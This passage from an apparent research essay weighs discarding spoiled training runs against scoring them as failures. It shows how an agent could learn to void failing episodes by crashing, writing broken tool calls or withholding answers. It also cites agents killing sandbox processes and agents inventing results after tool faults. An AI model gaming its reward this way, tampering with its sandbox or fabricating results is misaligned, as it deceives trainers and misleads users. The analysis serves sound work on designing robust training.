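As a result, the sign of the reward for each step affected when agents ended their episodes. One common formula, log D, is never positive, so every extra step lowers the agent's total reward. Agents trained with it did badly in environments where they were supposed to survive. Another, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and it encourages agents to loop near the expert's path without finishing the task. In a small example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert reaches a goal in two moves. By their figures, an agent that goes back once and repeats the first move gets about 37% more reward than the expert. The formula in an algorithm called AIRL can have either sign. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's actions from the expert's and the rewards are mostly negative, so agents commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

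Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform with only the reward's sign to guide it. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every action, which gave the agent the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep from falling, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. With the same kind of positive reward, an agent controlling a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block completely failed to match the expert, even with a working discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

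They solved this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too, and the arm then quickly learned to imitate its demonstrators. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.5 and the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step. If the absorbing state gives zero reward, ending the episode avoids all the remaining negative rewards. If it also gives −0.5 per step, its discounted rewards add up to −50, the same as continuing the episode forever at −0.5 per step, so the agent gains nothing by ending early.

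### What the agent must be able to do

An agent can gain from voiding only if it has some idea of which runs are going badly. Under the discard rule, a rough idea is enough, because the runs it voids only need a lower chance of success than the average run.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to monitor a coding agent and predict whether its run would fail, based on the number of steps so far and the three latest actions with their results. The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC, the probability that a run that later fails gets a higher risk score than one that later succeeds. Guessing gives 0.5. Five steps into runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor's AUC was 0.642 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.645 on SWE-bench Pro, both software-repair benchmarks. The same models without the training scored 0.494 and 0.450.

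These predictions are weak, but an agent could still use them to raise its score under the discard rule. Of the 213 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna in the SWE-bench Pro stopping test, 144 succeeded, or 68%. Liang and colleagues' percentages imply that the monitor stopped 70 runs, of which 40 would have succeeded. An agent that voided those 70 runs would have discarded more successes than failures, but its reported score would still have risen to 104 out of 143, or 73%, because the voided runs had a success rate of only 57%.

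Better predictions would allow a larger gain. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 32 runs that would have failed and 14 that would have succeeded. Leaving out all 46 would have raised Sonnet's score from 77% to 82%. All of these figures come from replaying complete runs, and no agent in the study voided a run.

Liang and colleagues, who wanted to save money, divide the total cost, including the monitor's, by the number of successes that survive, so stopping a run that would have succeeded makes the result worse. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor cut the cost per surviving success by 24% even though it stopped more than a quarter of the GPT-5.6 Luna runs that would have succeeded. The discard rule averages only over valid runs, so it would not have counted those lost successes.

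The agent may have better information than an outside monitor about whether a run will fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of three small language models. After the first round of a text-based crafting game, the probes predicted failure with an AUC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. Predictions from visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, were barely better than chance at that stage. The signal took longer to appear in a simulated online shop, where the AUC for one model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third, and the AUC for another started near chance.

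A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results don't establish that the models could have acted on it. But a language model computes its next action from its activations, so if broken tool calls earn more reward than working ones when failure is likely, training could teach the model to make broken calls when its activations indicate likely failure.

Work on simulated robots gives more direct evidence that an agent's own estimates can guide early stopping. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAST, a method for agents that learn to estimate the reward still to come. The agent ends the episode and starts again when its estimate falls below the median for the same step in recent episodes. An adjustment lets it continue for longer in unfamiliar situations. This stopping behavior is close to what an agent would learn under the discard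 rule, which rewards it for voiding any below-average run.

On Finger Turn Hard, a task in which the agent learns from images, LEAST made training converge about 30% faster. In a series of increasingly large mazes, the ordinary agent got stuck in dead ends and its score fell to around 60 out of 100, while the score of the agent with LEAST barely changed. LEAST needs reasonably good estimates before it starts stopping episodes. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the final score was 5,492 when LEAST started after 250,000 training steps and 6,836 when it started after 750,000. When LEAST stopped an episode, everything the agent had experienced up to that point stayed in its training data, whereas voiding removes bad results.

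Besides foreseeing failure, the agent must be able to cause a fault that the rule recognizes. This is easy for a language model that writes its own tool calls. Agents that run code have more options, and Pu and colleagues note that such an agent can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. It can write an infinite loop, use up its memory or send a series of requests that corrupts the state of its episode. An agent that plays a board game by choosing from a list of legal moves can't cause a fault unless one of those moves crashes the game.

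Finally, the agent has to void often enough during training for the training to have an effect. Consider a simple policy that chooses between going on and voiding, and voids with probability q. The average update pushes it toward voiding by an amount proportional to

q(1 − q)(b − p)

If the agent never voids a run (q = 0), training cannot reinforce voiding, however advantageous it would be. With a baseline of 0.5 and a 0.1 chance of success, the push toward voiding is about 90 times as strong at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.001. Voiding can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

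An agent can start learning to spoil runs from accidental faults. Pu and colleagues' main training run on everyday computer tasks included 259,200 episodes, so a fault that occurred once in a thousand episodes would have appeared about 260 times. The agent could have learned only from faults that its own actions made more likely, because training can't reinforce events it has no influence over, such as a power failure.

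AIXI could not learn about its own death in this way. Martin and colleagues prove that each danger AIXI survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe, because only death could correct this belief, and death would also end its learning. A trained policy continues from one episode to the next, so it can learn from failing episodes that it completes.

Testing alone doesn't provide this kind of practice, because a test normally leaves the model unchanged. An agent that voids a test run must have either learned the habit in training or inferred that a broken run would not count.

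## The case for discarding spoiled episodes

Trainers who discard spoiled episodes usually worry that a false score does more harm in training than a missing one. A false score can penalize the agent for a machine fault, and training on a garbled run can wreck the model. These trainers are usually not considering that an agent might void its own failing episodes.

### Faults the agent did not cause

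In the earlier group of three passes and a crash, scoring the crash 0 gave the crashed run the only negative weight. If a server was at fault, that update discourages the same kind of work that succeeded in the other three attempts. If the run is dropped instead, the model learns nothing from the group, which is the right outcome here.

Updates like this do limited harm if every run has the same chance of crashing, whatever the agent does. Scoring crashes as failures then lowers the expected reward of good and bad approaches in the same proportion. The better approach still gets a higher reward on average, though the training signal is weaker and noisier.

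Real faults affect longer runs more often, because each extra step is another chance for one to occur. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a server failure that crashes the run. Without crashes, a careful way of repairing the bug takes 50 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while a hasty way takes 10 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. Only 61% of the careful runs finish without a crash, so if crashes are scored as failures, their success rate falls to 48%. About 90% of the hasty runs finish, so their success rate falls only to 54%. The agent therefore learns to be hasty because the server is unreliable. Discarding the crashed runs restores the true comparison of 80% against 60%.

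In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on office and programming tasks through two existing harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with a separate remote sandbox for each run. At that scale, connection losses and platform errors were unavoidable. Song and colleagues cut off runs that exceeded a time limit, but when a sandbox failed to start or returned an HTTP error, they left the run out of both the advantage calculation and the update.

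They also describe a fault that looks just like a mistake by the agent. Many harnesses read a tool call while the model is still writing it, and in rare cases the parser cuts short a call that the model wrote correctly. A trainer who scored every unreadable call as a failure would penalize some correct calls.

With these safeguards, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 9.98 points on the ClawGym-Bench test through OpenClaw and 14.81 through Claude Code, and training stayed stable for 200 to 400 steps. The experiments vary the harness, algorithm and starting point but not the rule for faulty runs, so they don't establish how much excluding those runs contributed.

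### Discards that the agent can bring about

Trainers often discard runs for reasons beyond server faults. Song and colleagues also drop any run whose record splits into too many branches. A new branch appears when, for example, OpenClaw has the model redo a malformed tool call, so a model that keeps writing malformed calls can have its whole run discarded. Song and colleagues see little to learn from such runs and accept the loss of data.

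Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) discard runs on even broader grounds in *VeriGraph*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to analyse data by writing Python and to link each claim in its answer to the computation behind it. The trainer masks any run in which the agent fails to submit an answer within its 50-turn limit or makes no successful tool call.

| Reason for discarding | Trainers | Can the agent cause it? |
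|---|---|---|
| The sandbox fails to start | Song and colleagues | No, because it has not acted yet |
| The sandbox returns an HTTP error | Song and colleagues | Sometimes, for example by using up the memory |
| The record has too many branches | Song and colleagues | Yes, by repeating malformed calls |
| The agent submits no answer in time | Jin and colleagues | Yes, by not submitting |
| No tool call succeeds | Jin and colleagues | Yes, by writing only broken code |

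Under the reward scheme in *VeriGraph*, an agent could gain by withholding an answer. A run can earn up to 0.40 for code that executes, 0.15 for sound inferences and 0.35 for the final answer, with the total capped at 0.80. An agent that earns full marks for code and inferences but nothing for its answer gets 0.55. If the rest of its group earned 0.80, submitting that answer gives it a negative advantage, while letting its turns run out does not.

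Jin and colleagues also give a fixed penalty to a run with no submission. Because of the mask, the penalty can have an effect only through the group's average. If masked runs count toward that average, the penalty weakens the incentive to withhold an answer but doesn't remove it.

The mask is meant to stop the policy from "imitating its own malformed rollouts" early in training. But a run with no answer will rarely beat its group's average, so an update would seldom reinforce it anyway. A better argument for masking these runs is that the negative updates they produce can themselves do damage.

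### Malformed runs and unstable training

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of that argument in *SimpleTIR*. They trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading its output, starting from base models without showing them worked examples of the task. Ordinary training was unstable in this setting, with sudden jumps in the size of the updates and collapses in performance, but the same training limited to a single turn went smoothly.

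Xue and colleagues attribute the problem to the interpreter's output, which can look very different from the text a model was trained on. After reading it, the model writes more erratically and sometimes picks tokens it gave a very low probability. Those tokens become part of the input to the next turn, so the problem compounds. In one run they plot, the token probabilities are high in the first turn, improbable stretches appear in the second and third, and the fourth is nonsense.

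Xue and colleagues' filter masks a whole run if it contains what they call a void turn, which is a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The model may have written half a program, repeated itself, or ended its turn too soon. Void turns are rare in successful runs. The researchers treat them as a sign that the model's output has gone wrong, so a void turn doesn't necessarily mean the agent was trying to void its episode.

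Xue and colleagues mask the whole run because every token in it has the same advantage. If a model reasons well for three turns and fails in the fourth, a negative reward counts against all four. They argue that this unfairly penalizes working over several turns and pushes the model back toward answering in a single turn.

The rest of their argument concerns the size of the updates. For a token c in a run with advantage A, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores has a size proportional to

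ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

P(c) is the probability the model gives to token c, and the sum runs over every token it could have chosen. The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the square root is about 0.014 for the likely token and 1.4 for the unlikely one. Choosing the unlikely token therefore produces a gradient 99 times as large.

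The ratio can make this far worse. Trainers usually make several updates from one batch of runs, and they clip ρ to keep the policy from moving too far. Clipping stops the update for a token with a positive advantage once the token's probability has risen by a set amount, often 20%, but it puts no upper limit on ρ for a token with a negative advantage. If earlier updates have raised such a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, ρ is 100, and the penalty on that token is 100 times its usual strength. Garbled runs contain many improbable tokens and nearly always fail, so they are the runs most likely to produce such updates under the failure rule.

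Xue and colleagues compared their filter with several alternatives, all starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. The alternatives trained unstably, so the comparison uses each one's best score within 1,000 updates.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
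|---|---|---|
| Mask every run with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the run in the update | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |

Stopping a run at a void turn is the treatment closest to the failure rule, since a run that stops there hardly ever earns a reward. Masking those runs instead nearly doubled the AIME score. The model could not have raised this score by voiding hard problems, because the benchmark averages over all attempts and an attempt without a final answer can't be correct. If masking did encourage some voiding in training, the gain in stability far outweighed the harm.

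That is strong evidence for one setting, but it doesn't show that penalizing malformed runs always destabilizes training. Cursor counts Composer's broken calls as negative examples, and *Arctic-SWE* scores a malformed call −1. Neither project started from an untrained base model, which would presumably produce garbled output far more often.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, accept that the filter works but object that it depends on the code-and-answer format of these mathematics problems and would be hard to transfer to tasks such as web search. They add that it discards a considerable share of the training data. Xue and colleagues had already warned that void turns might not be a useful sign in other kinds of task. A research agent, for instance, might sensibly spend a turn planning.

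*RTPO* also offers another way to deal with the shared advantage. Li and colleagues split a run's reward, measured against the average, into three parts as seen from any one turn:

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

R is the run's reward and μ is the average reward. V is the expected reward just before the turn and Q is the expected reward just after it, so Q − V is the turn's own contribution. Suppose a run has an 80% chance of success, the agent makes a sound move that leaves that chance unchanged, and the server then crashes. If the average reward is 0.5 and the crash scores 0, R − μ is −0.5, made up of −0.8 for the crash, 0 for the move and +0.3 for the good position the run had already reached. Ordinary training gives the move the full −0.5, although it deserved no penalty.

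Li and colleagues estimate the middle part directly. They return to the same point in a run, let the model continue from there several times, and compare the results, working backward from the last turn. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 61.66 on eight benchmarks, against 53.71 for GRPO. Their main comparisons don't include *SimpleTIR*, so the criticism of its filter is supported only by argument. Still, if trainers can credit each turn separately, they no longer need to discard a whole run to protect its good early turns, although very large updates would remain a danger.

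### Answers cut off at a length limit

The most direct comparisons of masking and penalizing come from work on models that reason at length about mathematics problems. When an answer reaches the length limit, developers can either mask it (called overlong filtering) or give it a negative reward.

The DAPO paper, which introduced a training method in 2025, favoured masking. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it found that penalties could confuse a model by punishing sound reasoning for its length, and that masking made training steadier and improved results. The Skywork paper, from the same year, used a limit of 8,000 tokens and found no clear gain in performance from masking.

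*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with penalizing while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with successive limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage, the masked and penalized versions started from the same model.

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, masking was clearly better than penalizing. About 30% of answers exceeded the limit at the start of that stage, so penalties would have punished much unfinished but possibly sound reasoning. Masking's advantage shrank at 16,000 tokens and nearly disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the penalized model did better. Liu and colleagues then tested the two final models at their training limit and at twice that limit. AIME is the mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

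| Training at 32,000 tokens | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Penalized | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Penalized | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The penalized model scores higher in every column, but mostly by a small margin. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming problems is more persuasive. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to shorter answers, which fit more reasoning into the same space.

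They conclude that trainers should mask early in training and penalize later. But by the last stage, which had a generous length limit, the model had also had a lot of training and was working on harder problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from that of a better-trained model.

*Part I*, from August 2025, supports part of this. Its experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking raised accuracy substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. This result conflicts with Skywork's at the same limit, as does the result in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. The share of answers that overran may explain the difference, since masking can't matter much if few answers are cut off.

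These four comparisons all date from 2025, and the Skywork, AceReason and Qwen3 models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) comes closest to a later replication. Under full masking, its models improved early and declined later, which fits the advice to mask early and penalize late, although they were writing code.

### Voiding or less pressure to be brief

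*Part I* found longer answers under masking at 20,000 tokens. The model could have been voiding episodes, or it could merely have lost the pressure to be brief. The shorter answers at 8,000 tokens count against voiding, but they may result from selection. When the trainer masks everything beyond 8,000 tokens, it can reward the model only for solutions that fit, so the model gets more practice at short solutions than at long ones.

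At 20,000 tokens, many of the overlong answers were repetitive text that never reached an end. In the instruction-tuned model, the share of overlong answers that were repetitive in this way rose during training without masking, but fell and stayed low with masking. If the model had been rambling to void its episodes, that share should have risen with masking.

The share of overrunning answers that are repetitive can be misleading, though. Suppose 10 answers in 100 overrun without masking, and 5 of them are repetitive. If 20 in 100 overrun with masking and 5 are repetitive, the share falls from 50% to 25%, although the model repeats itself just as often. The other 15 might be real attempts at long solutions, or plausible-looking text that would never have reached an answer.

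*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* doubled the length limit at test time, which allows a rough check on whether the masked model's overlong answers were honest attempts. If they were, the extra room should help the masked model more than the penalized one. On AIME 2024, the masked model gained 2.2 points and the penalized model gained 1.6. On AIME 2025, the gains were 2.2 and 1.3. Some of the overlong answers probably did need more space, but these averages give no information about the ones that stayed wrong.

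To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to measure an answer's chance of success before it reaches the limit. With an 8,000-token limit, the researcher could pause answers at 4,000 tokens, let the model finish each one many times with the limit removed, and record how often it succeeds. The researcher could then let the model finish the same answers under the normal limit and record how often it overruns. If masking only removes the pressure to be brief, overruns should become more common regardless of an answer's chance of success. If the model is voiding answers it expects to fail, the increase should be concentrated in those whose chance of success is below the baseline.

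Hard problems complicate this, because they need long answers and often end in failure anyway. The researcher could also vary the limit at random and state it in the prompt. A model that is voiding has to write past whichever limit applies, so it has to write more when the limit is higher, while a model that writes at length because a problem is hard has no reason to do so, provided the problem fits within both limits.

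### Replies to the incentive objection

The main objection to discarding rests on Composer's broken calls and the unravelling example, in which an agent ended up voiding four out of five runs. Defenders of discarding have several replies.

The simplest rule is to discard only faults that the agent can't cause. A sandbox that fails to start clearly qualifies, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. If a sandbox crashes halfway through a run, someone has to work out whether the agent caused it. This rule also addresses only half of the case for discarding. It protects the agent from blame for server faults, but the model itself produces the garbled runs in *SimpleTIR*. A trainer who discards only server faults has to include those runs in the update, and they make training unstable.

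For garbled runs, the trainer can instead score the run as a failure and then mask it. This keeps the dangerous tokens out of the update, but the failure still lowers the baseline. In the unravelling example, when runs were scored before masking, voiding went no further than the two worst kinds of run. The agent still has some incentive to void runs, but that may be acceptable where the alternative is a collapsed model.

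Trainers can also switch from discarding spoiled episodes to penalizing them partway through training, as Liu and colleagues recommend for overlong answers. Early in training, malformed and unfinished runs are common and mostly accidental, so penalties would hit a large part of each batch. Later these runs are rarer, so a penalty affects fewer episodes. However, the agent may learn to void episodes while doing so goes unpenalized, and the trainer would then have to train that habit away.

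Another safeguard is a cap on the discard rate. Suppose machine faults normally spoil 2% of runs, and the trainer discards randomly chosen spoiled runs, up to 2% of each batch, and scores the other spoiled runs as failures. If the agent's voiding raises the share of spoiled runs to 10%, each has only a one-in-five chance of escaping a penalty. With a baseline of 0.5, that chance is just low enough that the agent gains nothing by voiding a run with a 0.1 chance of success. An agent with no chance of success would still gain by voiding, because it might escape the penalty.

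A strict cap on discards works badly during a real outage. If the cap is 2% and the servers spoil 20% of runs, nine-tenths of the spoiled runs count as failures, and the agent is penalized for server faults. It would be better to pause training when the discard rate exceeds the cap and find out what happened.

Trainers can also make faults rarer. Song and colleagues isolate each run in its own sandbox so that runs can't interfere with one another. To deal with the faulty parser, they parse the model's whole turn once, after it has finished. They also wait for a run's records to stop changing before collecting them, because a harness may still be retrying something in the background.

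More reliable infrastructure weakens both the case for discarding spoiled episodes and the objection to it. If the chance of a server failure in the earlier example were 0.01% per step instead of 1%, the careful method would succeed 79.6% of the time and the hasty one 59.9%, even with every crash scored as a failure. The agent would learn the careful method whether or not crashed episodes were discarded. Trainers have the most to gain from discarding when their machines fail often, which is also when a few extra failures caused by the agent are hardest to notice.

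## The case for scoring spoiled episodes as failures

The failure rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing those extra failures. A crash scores no more than a wrong answer, so an agent gains nothing by causing one. In the unravelling example, the agent would finish every run instead of voiding four out of five.

### Intention, auditing and the user

A trainer who scores spoiled sessions as failures doesn't need to know why the agent spoiled them, which can be hard to work out. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning in a large collection of environments, lists agents that ended their own sessions by killing the program executing their commands, killing the process on which the rest of the sandbox depends, or moving system libraries. Agents probed the platform in 25 environments, including in 23 of the 146 sessions of one hacking exercise. They may have been exploring, making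 mistakes or trying to escape a bad score.

The rule is also easy to audit, since the reported score is successes divided by attempts. Under the discard rule, an auditor also needs to know which runs the trainer left out, and that record may not exist. When Pu and colleagues trained an agent on everyday computer tasks, they dropped runs that their server had spoiled but didn't log how many, so they can't give an exclusion rate. They list retraining with every dropped run scored as a failure as future work. In their software-repair test, they scored missing results as failures, giving a 0 to each of the 5 tasks, out of 500, whose software they couldn't obtain. A reader can therefore calculate that leaving those five out would have raised the result from 47.9% to 48.4%.

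The failure rule also matches what a user gets. If an agent runs out of memory halfway through a repair, the user still has the bug. Avoiding such crashes is part of doing the job well, and an agent has an incentive to avoid them only if they lower its score. Cursor took this approach to fix Composer's broken calls, counting them as negative examples.

### How low the score must be

A score of zero for a crash is low enough only if no ordinary result scores below zero. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns w and a crash earns V. An agent with probability p of being right expects p + (1 − p)w from going on, so crashing pays whenever

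p < (V − w) / (1 − w)

| Correct | Wrong | Crash | Crashing pays when the chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | below 50% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | below 25% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | never |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | never |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | never |

In the second row, an agent with a 10% chance of success expects −0.8 from answering, so it gains 0.8 by crashing. To remove this gain for every agent, the trainer has to score a crash no higher than the worst ordinary outcome still open to the agent, which doesn't require estimating any agent's chance of success. Scoring the crash slightly lower than that also deters an agent that is certain to fail.

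The fifth row comes from *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which trained models on mathematics and gave −2 to a response with no final answer in the required box. When several penalties add up, outcomes can be ranked in the wrong order without anyone noticing. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any run that fails to finish. A finished run gets a rubric score, minus 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. A finished run with a rubric score of 0 and no reasoning therefore gets −0.6, which is lower than the score for not finishing.

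A crash that scores only slightly better than a wrong answer can do as much harm as one that scores far better. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so when a group contains only two different scores, the size of the gap between them has no effect. Suppose an agent tries a hard question eight times, gives seven wrong answers, each scored −1, and crashes once. If the crash scores 0, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If the crash scores −0.99, the advantages are the same.

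*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this result in training. The models avoided wrong answers by saying "I don't know" rather than by crashing, but the incentive is the same. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 23.0% of a set of factual questions correctly. After training with a score of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it abstained on 83.0% of the questions and got only 11.9% right. When abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, the trained model never abstained and got 37.0% right. Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always give abstaining a positive advantage. If a crash scored above a wrong answer, crashing would presumably spread in the same way once the agent had stumbled on it.

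### Scoring a crash below a wrong patch

Pu and colleagues scored spoiled episodes below ordinary failures when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,639 software-repair tasks, with 16 attempts per task and up to 80 turns per attempt. A patch (a set of changes to the code) that failed its tests scored 0. An attempt scored −0.2 if it crashed, timed out, produced no patch, or produced one that could not be applied to the code. Pu and colleagues wanted to separate attempts that produced nothing to test from those that produced a wrong patch, without giving partial credit for what the patch contained.

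This ordering encourages the agent to submit a patch that applies, however poor. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts produce wrong patches and one times out. The advantage formula given earlier assigns −3.87 to the timeout and +0.26 to each wrong patch, so the update makes the wrong patches more likely. If timeouts scored zero, the group would have produced no update. If one attempt succeeds, 14 fail their tests and one times out, the advantages are more sensible, at +3.8 for the success, −0.2 for each wrong patch and −1.0 for the timeout.

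Submitting something is a useful habit for an agent that keeps running out of turns, but it can also become a way of giving up. Suppose a repair scores 1, a timeout −0.2 and a wrong patch 0. An agent that keeps working has a 5% chance of repairing the bug, a 60% chance of timing out and a 35% chance of submitting a wrong patch, so its expected score is 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.07. Adding a comment to the code and submitting that scores 0, so the agent does better by abandoning the repair. With a 60% risk of a timeout, continuing gives a higher expected score only if the chance of success is above 12%.

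The trained model solved 47.9% of the test tasks, up from 31.3%, so the scheme is at least compatible with a large improvement. It is unknown how much the −0.2 penalty contributed, because Pu and colleagues publish no comparison with scoring crashes as zero, and their experiments on individual training choices all use the everyday computer tasks, where they did not use the penalty.

### A penalty that grows with length

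A fixed penalty treats an answer just over the length limit very differently from one just under it. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded penalty instead. It is 0 for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, grows steadily over the next 4,096 tokens, and reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480. The trainer adds it to the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

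| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

An answer that the limit cuts off before it reaches a result scores −2, one point below a short wrong answer. A stuck model therefore scores higher by stopping and guessing than by writing until it hits the limit. The penalty is softer than a fixed one because it starts small, so a correct answer that runs slightly too long still earns a positive reward.

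The penalty's size has to fit the rest of the reward scheme. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the penalty to agents with different budgets and halves it because its task reward runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1.

Evidence for the graded penalty is modest. When Yu and colleagues added it to their training recipe, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 38% to 41%. They added their techniques one after another, starting with masking, so the 3-point gain may depend on the order. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either masking or the graded penalty in a 3-billion-parameter model that learned a number puzzle. In that experiment, the penalty produced the shortest answers, which left the model less room to explore.

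### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, asked how large the penalty for a bad ending must be for an agent to avoid that ending whenever it can. In their simplest example, every move carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two moves away, and an unsafe state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state carries the same penalty as any other move, the best plan is to go straight there, for a total penalty of 1 instead of 2. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is greater than 2.

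For the general case they derive a threshold:

R̄ = min{ Rmin, (Rmin − Rmax) × D / C }

Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, over all starting points and all policies that eventually end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when each action has only one possible result and falls toward 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. In the example, Rmin is −1, Rmax is 0, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives −2.

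Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if the bad ending scores below R̄, the policy with the highest reward also has the lowest possible chance of reaching that ending, whatever the task's other rewards are. It is better to treat R̄ as a level that is certainly low enough than as the exact threshold they present, because a milder penalty that ignored D still produced safe policies when they made the moves in their example quite random.

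The formula can give a crash score far lower than a trainer needs. For example, a coding agent might earn 1 for success, lose 0.02 per step and have 100 steps, with no randomness. The formula gives (−0.02 − 1) × 100 = −102, because it has to allow for tasks that give the maximum reward at every step. Under the actual scheme, the worst ordinary outcome is 100 wasted steps, for a total of −2, so for a trainer who knows the scheme, a score of −2 for a crash is enough.

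Larger penalties have drawbacks. In a small grid with a pool of lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents given light penalties still ended up in the lava, while heavy penalties slowed learning. They then had agents estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the best and worst returns they expected. In a simulated navigation task where every collision ended the episode, these agents collided far less often than agents trained with three existing algorithms, which had learned short, risky routes. The safer agents also earned less reward for the task, and the researchers describe the agents' policies as very risk-averse.

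The less an agent's choices affect whether it crashes, the larger the penalty the formula requires. If its choices have no effect, as in a power failure, no penalty can help.

### Useful methods that crash

Penalizing server faults can steer an agent away from a better method, as it did in the comparison of careful and hasty repairs. Suppose a method that relies on a fragile remote service succeeds 80% of the time when nothing crashes, but the infrastructure crashes in 30% of runs that use it. If a crash scores 0, the method earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average. A method that never crashes and succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.6, so the agent learns to use that one instead, and scoring crashes below 0 widens the gap.

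| Score for a crash | Average reward of the fragile method | Crash rate below which it beats the safe method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 25% |
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 20% |
| −1 | 0.26 | 11% |

Whether the agent has learned the wrong lesson depends on where it will be deployed. If the service crashes as often for users as it does in training, the fragile method would give them a repair only 56% of the time, and the safe method is better. If the crashes come from overloaded training servers, the agent has given up a method that would have served users better.

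There is little direct evidence that this happens in language models. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems using Python. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response whose code failed to run. The penalty did not improve the model's performance. They suspect that the model wrote overly simple code to avoid errors, but they don't report measuring this. The penalty may also have been redundant, since their models learned to write more code that ran even without it.

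Some trainers deliberately penalize an agent less for failing if it tries a demanding method. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a coding model could use a tool that stress-tests a solution and reports how long it takes to run. The penalty for failing was 0.2 if the model had used the tool and 1 if it had not used any tool. This encourages the model to use the tool, but a model that predicts it will fail can also call the tool needlessly to reduce its penalty by 0.8.

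The failure rule has another drawback for models that still produce a lot of garbled output. It keeps those runs in the update, which brings the instability that Xue and colleagues found.

### Hidden faults and invented results

If reporting a fault scores as badly as failing, an agent may do better by hiding the fault. Suppose a database query fails and the agent can't get the figure it needs. Saying so scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the grader would accept an invented figure 5% of the time, inventing one scores an average of 0.05. If the trainer scores a missing answer −0.2, the gain from inventing one rises to 0.25.

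Agents do give invented results after faults. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into the tools of four agents and graded 2,100 runs. The agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result in 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the model. In one case, a faulty read returned only half of a table, and the agent added up that half and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750.

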